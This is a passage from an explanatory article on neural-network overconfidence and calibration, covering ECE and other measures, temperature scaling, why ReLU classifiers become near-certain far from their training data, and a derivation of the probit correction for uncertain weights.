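# Neural-network overconfidence and the probit correction for uncertain weights

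## Confidence, calibration and uncertain weights

A neural-network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a probability that its answer is right. That probability is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its answers are right less often than its confidence implies. This matters when people act on the confidence, as when a clinic accepts the classifier's answer above some level of confidence and asks a doctor below it. A finite set of training examples leaves the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) partly undetermined. One family of methods corrects overconfidence by estimating how much a prediction depends on this uncertainty and reducing the confidence to match.

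The problem is clear in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, a validation study of a three-class classifier for emergency departments. The classifier got four images wrong. As a safeguard, the researchers tried setting aside every image below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.80 kept 94% of the images and set aside two of the four errors. But one error had a recorded probability of 1.00, and no threshold they evaluated set it aside.

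A well-calibrated classifier will still be wrong about once in every 100 predictions it makes with 99% confidence, so a single error at that level is not a fault. The problem here is the reported confidence of 1.00. Even allowing for rounding, it implies fewer than one error in 200 such predictions, and it gives a doctor no reason to check the answer. Judging whether this classifier is overconfident in general would take many predictions, and four errors are too few.

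### From logits to confidence

A network first turns an input x into raw scores, or logits. With two classes a single logit z is enough. Its sign decides the class, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of the positive class:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 into 0.88, and a logit of 4 into 0.98. A strongly negative logit means a confident prediction of the other class, so the confidence is σ(|z|).

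With K classes there are K logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability. For two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest increase in one of them can change the probabilities a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and found that its mean confidence was 91%.

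Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a network is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so the confidence of an individual prediction can still be badly off. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even a perfectly calibrated confidence need not equal the true chance of being right on a particular input.

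### Measuring the gap

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same value. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin B_m and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

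In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) sorts nine example predictions on images of cats, dogs and toads into five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty. Italics mark the wrong predictions.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, *0.51* | 0.545 | 1/2 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.64, 0.70, *0.63* | 0.688 | 3/4 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
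| 0.8–1.0 | *0.92*, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.867 | 2/3 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

The weighted average is 0.104. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above. The number of bins also matters at full scale. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many versions of one image classifier and found that more accurate versions had either lower or higher ECE depending on the number of bins. With more bins, each bin has fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier, and this noise inflates the gap more for less accurate models.

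ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. In the table, the middle bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. The mean maximum confidence over the nine predictions is 0.716, and six of the nine answers are right (0.667), so on balance the predictions are overconfident by about five points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses mean confidence minus accuracy as a separate measure for this reason. Neither measure detects errors that cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example where half the predictions in a bin are 0.35, half are 0.65, and the right value for all of them is 0.5. The bin's gap is zero although every prediction is off by 0.15.

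The most serious objection is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. Suppose seven images in ten show cats. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. One that is always right, with confidence 0.9, has an ECE of 0.1, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the first.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. The classifier that is always right scores 0.11, while the one that always answers "cat" scores 0.80 even if it splits the remaining 0.3 between dogs and toads in the correct proportions. As Guo and colleagues note, expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Confident errors dominate the average. In Pavlovic's nine predictions, the three wrong answers account for more than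 four fifths of the total, and the average, 1.30, is worse than the 1.10 that comes from giving every class one third. The expected Brier score is also lowest at the true probabilities, but it penalizes confident errors less. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), so a single prediction can never score more than 2. Both scores mix accuracy with calibration, so a better NLL may come from either.

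AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for random ranking and 100% for perfect separation. It works equally well for measuring how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Only the order counts, so AUROC can be high even when the confidences are badly miscalibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for separating real digits from the noise images that got 91% mean confidence from the digit classifier, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. A monitoring system with a well-chosen threshold could use those scores, but they are unreliable as probabilities.

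### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for miscalibration, divides all logits by the same positive constant T for every input. The probabilities move closer together when T is above 1 and further apart when it is below 1. With T = 2, a two-class logit of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

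Practitioners choose T by minimising NLL on labelled examples held out from training. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that this is easy because NLL is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes confidence towards certainty. With a small held-out set, this makes overconfidence worse, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. They trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events vary too much or too little.

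Guo and colleagues used a single temperature to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% and its NLL from 1.50 to 1.04 on small photographs in 100 classes. The error rate stayed at 27.8%. But dividing by a single temperature treats all inputs alike, so a network that is equally sure about a clear photograph and a meaningless one will still be equally sure about both afterwards.

### Overconfidence on ordinary test data

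Those figures come from Guo and colleagues, whose work made overconfidence a standard topic. They compared that ResNet with LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. LeNet made more mistakes (45% against 28%), but its average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's confidence was far above its accuracy. Across most of their datasets and networks, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

In their explanation, a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training NLL by becoming more confident, so further training keeps increasing its confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it. Network size cannot fully explain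 overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, is inherently overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent ones, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Model size and the amount of pretraining data did not fully explain the difference, so they suspected that the architecture played a part.

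Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that newer image networks tended to be underconfident instead. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. But it could make calibration worse on badly corrupted images. For EVA, another new network, it raised ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. That makes sense, since correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, while accuracy drops on corrupted images. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four medical datasets, where higher error again went with higher ECE.

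Some recent networks are still overconfident. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed model that answers questions about pictures. Its confidence, computed from the probabilities of the words it produced, was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports overconfidence across model families on questions about medical images, with larger models more accurate but no better calibrated. The direction of the error depends on the network and the data, so one has to measure it. A method that can only lower confidence would help Erol's model but worsen ConvNeXt's predictions on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

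### Uncertain weights

Training produces a single setting of the weights, a point estimate, which temperature scaling leaves fixed. The softmax output at that setting reflects only the uncertainty due to noise in the labels, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if people split evenly over whether a scrawled digit is a 1 or a 7, the right prediction is 0.5 for each, and more training data will not change that.

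The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to fix the weights. Many settings of the weights may fit the training examples about equally well but give different predictions for a new input. More data of the right sort would resolve these differences. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, stress that an ordinary classifier's output probabilities leave out epistemic uncertainty. The boundary between the two kinds is partly a matter of convention. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, a blurred digit might be ambiguous to a network given only the image, but clear to one also given the rest of the postcode.

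The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over weight settings w before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the training labels, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. That yields the posterior, p(w | data). A prediction then averages over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

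Suppose three weight settings are equally plausible and give logits of 4, 1 and −2 at some input. The corresponding probabilities of the positive class are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.12, which average to 0.61. If training had produced only the first setting, the classifier's confidence would have been 98%. Even the middle setting, whose logit equals the mean of the three, gives 73%. If all three logits had been 1, the average would have stayed at 0.73, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.61 comes entirely from the spread of the logits.

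Averaging predictions over several weight settings can lower confidence even when every setting favours the same class. Logits of 6, 4 and 2 all favour the positive class, but their average probability is 0.953, compared with 0.982 at the mean logit of 4. The sigmoid flattens out as the logit grows, so moving from 4 to 6 adds less probability than moving from 4 to 2 removes. For any number of classes, the confidence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average confidence of the separate settings, though it can be higher than that of the least confident setting.

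Whether 0.61 is the correct number depends on whether the three settings are equally plausible and cover the possibilities the data leave open. If the classifier is right on 73% of such inputs, the single middle setting was better calibrated than the average.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. In the two-class case, the probit correction approximates it by dividing the mean logit by a factor that grows with the logit variance, which is the spread in the logit caused by uncertainty about the weights. To be useful, the correction must lower confidence where it should, especially on inputs far from the training data, where networks built from ReLU units (which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero) become almost certain. The resulting confidence must also match accuracy. A divisor that is far too large would meet the first requirement but leave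 confidence well below accuracy on those inputs.

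## Why ReLU classifiers become more confident far from their training data

Each ReLU unit is either on, and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, or off, and outputs zero. While no unit switches, the network is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant). If the input keeps moving in any fixed direction, the units eventually stop switching, and each logit then changes linearly with distance. The gaps between the logits almost always keep widening, so the softmax gives one class a probability close to 1.

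### One linear function per region

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the pattern. Let its logit be

z(x) = 3·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

Below x = 0, both units are off and the logit is −1. Between 0 and 1, only the unit that computes max(0, x) is on, so the logit is 3x − 1. Above 1, both units are on and the logit is 3x − (x − 1) − 1 = 2x. The graph is therefore three connected straight pieces, and the outer two extend indefinitely.

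Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the same structure for deep networks. With two hidden layers, the vector of logits is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where W_i and b_i are the weights and biases of layer i. D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off, so multiplying by it has the same effect as the ReLU. Multiplying everything out gives

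f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

V has one row per class, and row v_k contains the rate at which the logit of class k changes with each input feature.

V and a depend on x only through the pattern of units that are on and off. Inputs with the same pattern form a region and share the same V and a. N hidden units can form at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, depending on whether its sum is positive, so every region is a convex set with flat sides. Since finitely many regions cover an infinite space, some must extend to infinity. Convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure.

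### What happens along a ray

Multiplying an input x by a growing number δ moves it outward along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues proved that if no region's matrix V contains two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class k whose softmax probability at δx tends to 1 as δ tends to infinity.

The proof first shows that the ray eventually stays in a single region. There are only finitely many regions, so a ray that kept changing regions would have to return to one it had left. This is impossible because each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

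Inside that last region, the logit of class k exceeds the logit of class j by

δ(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to δ, and the constants matter less and less. A tie for the largest value requires v_k·x = v_j·x. Because the rows differ, this can happen only if x lies on one of finitely many planes through the origin. These planes take up no volume, hence "almost every" x. Finally, the probability of class k is

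1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−lead over class j))

and every exponential in the sum tends to zero.

In the small network above, scaling the input x = 1 by δ gives a logit of 2δ. The confidence is 0.881 at δ = 1, 0.982 at δ = 2 and 0.99995 at δ = 5. It would rise the same way even if the training data contained nothing beyond x = 1.

The theorem's condition excludes cases like the other side of the same network, where the logit is −1 for every input below zero and the confidence in the negative class therefore stays at 0.731. If the network is written with two logits instead of one, the two rows of V in that region are identical. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows in a real network, unless the network's output were constant anyway. Even if a region did have identical rows, only inputs in that region would avoid the growth in confidence.

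The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give a distance at which confidence becomes high. Confidence may not rise steadily along a ray, since the ray may cross several regions before it reaches the last one, and the predicted class may change along the way. The final predicted class may also be unrelated to the input.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) showed in *Know Your Limits* that scaling a single feature, rather than the whole input, is enough to make the classifier more confident if that feature changes each class's logit at a different rate. Hoffmann and Klein (2026) extend this to any group of features in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*. The fixed features add a constant to each sum in the first layer, like an extra bias, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are the features that grow.

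For example, Hoffmann and Klein predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The training visits took place between 2005 and 2008, and the test visits between 2016 and 2025. A scan from 2025 may look ordinary, but its date is far outside the training range. On synthetic and real data, they found that predictions reached their limiting form just a few years beyond the patient's recorded history.

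### Why no fixed temperature or threshold helps

A temperature T divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows in proportion to δ still grows without limit. With T = 3, the confidence in the example is 0.661 at δ = 1 and 0.966 at δ = 5, and it reaches 0.99995 at δ = 15 instead of δ = 5. The confidence still approaches 1, but δ must be three times as large to reach any given level. A temperature of 1,000 would hold the confidence at δ = 1,000 down to 0.881, but it would also reduce the confidence at δ = 1 to 0.5005, making the confidence useless for ordinary inputs. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) plot a toy problem with two classes in which the network is still overconfident far from the data after they fit the best temperature.

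Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not reliably filter out inputs far from the training data. Suppose a system rejects every prediction with confidence below 0.99. The classifier's confidence exceeds 0.99 for almost any input far enough from the training data, and the same is true for any other threshold below 1. The system therefore rejects borderline cases near the training data but accepts the distant inputs.

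Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, using random noise multiplied by 10,000. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks trained on five image datasets accepted at least 99.4% of the noise.

Adding a "none of these" class gives no guarantee either. The classifier picks the class with the largest v_k·x, which need not be the extra one. In the same experiments, a digit classifier with such a class rejected all the scaled-up noise. But when Rashid and colleagues moved noise images 10,000 units in random directions, it accepted 99.9% of them.

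Under a similar condition on V, Ulmer and Cinà proved that three measures of uncertainty computed from several networks stop responding to distance, because each settles to a constant as a feature grows. The measures are the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information between weights and label, which measures how much the networks disagree. The constant can indicate high uncertainty if the networks are certain of different classes, but it can equally well indicate none.

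The divisor has to grow as the input moves away from the training data to keep confidence down at every distance. The divisor in the probit correction grows this way, and Kristiadi and colleagues proved that it keeps the limiting confidence below 1 in the two-class case.

### Networks whose confidence fades with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are

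f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the x_l are the training inputs and the α_kl are weights. Every training input contributes a bump that fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all of them every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes j and k, add up |α_jl − α_kl| over all training inputs, and let A be the largest of these sums. Two logits can then differ by at most A·e^(−γr²), and every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

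r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Because of the logarithm, making A a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.40.

So it is possible to build a classifier that becomes less confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem, and later work obtained such guarantees by changing the architecture. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the joint confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data.

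Rashid and colleagues add an extra class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared outputs of the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits of a ReLU network grow at most in proportion to δ, while this one grows like δ², so it eventually exceeds them. In their test with noise scaled by 10,000, the method rejected every distant input on all five datasets.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues changed the training but kept the architecture. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of every training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises high confidence on them. The noise is either random or made by shuffling the pixels of training images, with some blurring afterwards. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) starts from each noise image, searches for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence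 there. The search can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They compared both methods with plain training on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). All the networks, including the plain ones, used weight decay, which by itself reduces overconfidence. The table gives the results for plain training, CEDA and ACET, in that order. "Searched noise" means the most confident image that a longer search found near each noise image.

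| Trained on | Test error (%) | Mean confidence on noise | Mean confidence on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.463 / 0.100 / 0.100 | 1.000 / 0.102 / 0.162 |
| SVHN | 3.53 / 3.50 / 3.52 | 0.720 / 0.100 / 0.100 | 1.000 / 0.946 / 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 / 8.87 / 8.44 | 0.825 / 0.100 / 0.100 | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 / 32.74 / 32.24 | 0.614 / 0.010 / 0.010 | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.013 |

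The lowest possible confidence is 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred, so both methods did as well as they could on plain noise. On every dataset except MNIST, however, a search close to the noise images still found inputs that CEDA networks classified with near-certainty. ACET networks' confidence stayed low under the same search. Both methods changed the test error by less than one percentage point.

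ACET also lowered confidence on some real images, but not on others. The plain CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.800 on house numbers, and ACET lowered it to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, the mean was 0.764 with both plain training and ACET.

The theorem still applies to networks trained with CEDA or ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. To test this, Hein and colleagues took random noise images and multiplied each by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The next table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials and the share of scaled images that still got more than 95% confidence after the researchers clipped the pixel values back to the range from 0 to 1.

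| Trained on | Factor, plain | Factor, ACET | Over 95% after clipping, plain | Over 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Scaling the input could always raise confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem predicts. ACET increased the scaling needed by an enormous factor on MNIST, by less than a factor of two on SVHN, and not at all on CIFAR-100.

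Training on real photographs instead of noise has the same limitation. Outlier Exposure, for example, uses a large collection of unrelated images to train a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes. Rashid and colleagues plotted the network's confidence on a toy problem and found that it fell at first as inputs moved away from the training data, then rose again further out. A network trained with this method on CIFAR-10 accepted all of the noise scaled by 10,000.

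### How far the theorem reaches

Many current networks use smooth units such as the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows in a straight line on the other, but a network contains units facing in both directions, so its output can grow on both sides. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU makes no difference far away from it.

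Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers (the architecture of most language models), can keep confidence from tending to 1 far from the training data. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input, so doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged. Because the divisor depends on the input, the network is no longer piecewise affine. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence can tend to 1 only if the winning class's lead grows without limit. They conclude that layer normalisation rules this out, because everything computed from the normalised activations stays bounded. This holds as long as no connection carries the input around the normalisation to the logits. Batch normalisation does not prevent the lead from growing, because when the trained network is in use, it relies on averages stored during training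 and is therefore an affine step.

Bounded logits can still produce overconfidence if the bound is high, because a lead of 10 between two classes already gives a confidence of 0.99995. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied whether outputs stay bounded in infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained to convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set and every input.

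But they also prove that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Across all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, networks with layer normalisation can produce arbitrarily large outputs. So each network's outputs are bounded, but the architecture alone does not determine the bound.

Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the target, and the one without explained 31%. On proteins in the training range, the figures were about 60% and 58%. This supports the idea that bounded outputs help, but the task involved no class probabilities, so it gives no direct evidence on calibration.

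The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so noise multiplied by 28 is not a valid image, and a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply directly to images. Their clipping experiment shows that plain networks can also be overconfident when pixel values stay within the valid range, but the inputs are unusual. At a factor of 28.1, clipping sets about 96% of the values in a uniform noise image to the maximum, which leaves a nearly blank white picture.

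For more realistic images, confidence often falls as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training set. As the inputs became more unfamiliar, the predictions moved closer to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels, which usually means low confidence.

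Kang and colleagues explain that the weight matrices in the later layers respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs align poorly with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. This is consistent with the theorem, because multiplying an input by a large number strengthens the signal, whereas changing the content of an image at a normal brightness tends to weaken it. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. The noise that got a confidence of 1.000 from every plain network was also found by a deliberate search.

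A network can be less confident on unfamiliar images and still be too confident. The plain CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on images of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers, so all of the network's answers on those images were wrong.

A method that rejects distant inputs can still accept many unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data. Rashid and colleagues tested a detector called DDU, which fits a probability density to the last hidden layer's outputs on the training data and rejects inputs where the density is low. In the MNIST tests, DDU accepted none of the noise scaled by 10,000, while the standard network accepted all of it. But on six sets of images with normal pixel values, including letters, clothing and unscaled noise, DDU accepted 47.7% on average, compared with 10.9% for the standard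 network.

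## How the probit approximation shrinks a logit

For a two-class classifier with uncertain weights, the probability of the positive class is the sigmoid averaged over all plausible weight settings. The probit correction replaces that average with a formula:

P(positive class | x) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here m is the mean of the logit at the input x, and v is its variance. When v is zero, the divisor is 1 and the formula returns the ordinary confidence. The derivation replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve whose average over a Gaussian is known, then converts the result back to a sigmoid.

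### From uncertain weights to an uncertain logit

Suppose that only the last layer's weights w are uncertain, and that their posterior is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The last hidden layer turns the input x into a vector of features h, and the logit is the weighted sum a = wᵀh. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so a has the distribution N(m, v) with

m = μᵀh and v = hᵀΣh

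For example, take two features with values 2 and 1, mean weights of 1.5 and 1, and independent errors with variance 0.2 in each weight. Then m = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 and v = 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. If the two errors had a covariance of −0.1, they would partly cancel and v would fall to 0.6.

Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, explains why this step makes the problem so much smaller. Changing the weights in any direction perpendicular to h leaves the logit as it was, so only the spread along h matters. An integral over thousands of weights becomes an integral over one number:

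∫ σ(a) N(a | m, v) da

The only approximation so far is the Gaussian posterior. If the weights of earlier layers are uncertain too, the logit is no longer linear in the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues then expand the logit to first order around the mean weights. This gives v = dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to all the weights.

### Swapping the sigmoid for a Gaussian curve

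The remaining integral has no closed form, but the sigmoid closely resembles Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and like the sigmoid, it rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Machine-learning papers call Φ the probit function, which is where the correction gets its name.

To line the curves up, stretch Φ horizontally by using Φ(λa), and choose λ so that both curves have the same slope at a = 0. The sigmoid's slope there is σ(0)(1 − σ(0)) = 1/4. The slope of Φ(λa) is λ/√(2π). Setting these equal gives

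λ = √(2π)/4 = √(π/8) ≈ 0.627

*Logistic approximation to the logistic-normal integral* (Crooks, 2007) matches the slope at the origin, which is a classifier's decision boundary, because small errors matter most there.

The average of Φ(λa) over a Gaussian has an exact answer:

∫ Φ(λa) N(a | m, v) da = Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v))

The proof uses a second Gaussian variable X, independent of a, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ². For any value of a, the probability that X is below a is Φ(λa). Averaging Φ(λa) over a gives the probability that X < a, which is the left-hand side.

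The same probability can be worked out from the difference X − a. The difference of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Its mean is −m and its variance is 1/λ² + v. The probability that it is negative is

Φ(m / √(1/λ² + v))

Multiplying top and bottom by λ gives the right-hand side.

With λ² = π/8, the average is Φ(√(π/8) · m/√(1 + πv/8)). Applying the approximation Φ(√(π/8)·x) ≈ σ(x) in reverse turns this into σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)), the probit correction. For a mean logit of 4, it gives:

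| Logit variance v | Divisor | Corrected logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 3.39 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.63 | 0.653 |

A variance of 1 hardly matters at this logit, because most plausible logits lie between 2 and 6, where the sigmoid is close to 1. With a variance of 10, the standard deviation is 3.2, and about one in ten plausible weight settings predicts the other class.

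### Origins of the correction

The approximation predates its use in neural networks. In *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures*, Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) worked on expert systems that store tables of conditional probabilities on a graph of linked variables. They wanted those probabilities to be imprecise at first and become more precise as the system recorded more cases.

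MacKay brought the idea to neural networks in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992). He argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior, and he called the result of his approximation a "moderated" output. In his demonstration, moderated outputs performed better than those of the single most probable network. Kristiadi and colleagues also credit MacKay with showing experimentally that uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data. These results support averaging on the problems he tried, but the gain may not carry over to every network, since moderation can only help where the original outputs were too confident.

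### Matching a slope or matching moments

The constant π/8 comes from matching the slope of the scaled probit function to that of the sigmoid at zero. Some descriptions call the correction moment matching, and the logit does enter the formula only through its mean, m, and variance, v.

The sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution, which has mean 0 and variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29. The exact average is therefore the probability that a logistic variable is below a. The correction replaces the logistic variable with a Gaussian one that has the same density at zero but a smaller variance, 8/π ≈ 2.55.

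Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings of normal variables*, matches the variance instead. He replaces the logistic variable with a Gaussian of variance π²/3, adds v, and converts back to a logistic distribution with the same total variance. The result has the same form, with 3/π² ≈ 0.304 in place of π/8 ≈ 0.393, so it shrinks logits less.

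Daunizeau found this version slightly overconfident, so he fitted the constant to simulated averages, for mean logits from −10 to 10 and variances from 1/16 to 256, and got 0.368. He reports that the remaining error is below 2%. This must mean an absolute error below 0.02, because the relative error is larger for small probabilities. At m = −4 and v = 1, for example, the fitted formula gives 0.032, but the exact average is 0.028.

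### How large the error is

Checking these constants requires exact values. Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, gives a recursion that provides them whenever m is a whole multiple of v. Let e(m) be the average probability of the negative class when the mean logit is m. Then e(0) = 1/2 by symmetry, and

e(m + v) = e^(−m − v/2) · (1 − e(m))

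The recursion holds because moving the centre of a Gaussian with variance v from m to m + v multiplies its density at a by e^(a − m − v/2). Multiplying the negative-class probability, 1/(1 + e^a), by the factor e^a gives the positive-class probability, whose average is 1 − e(m).

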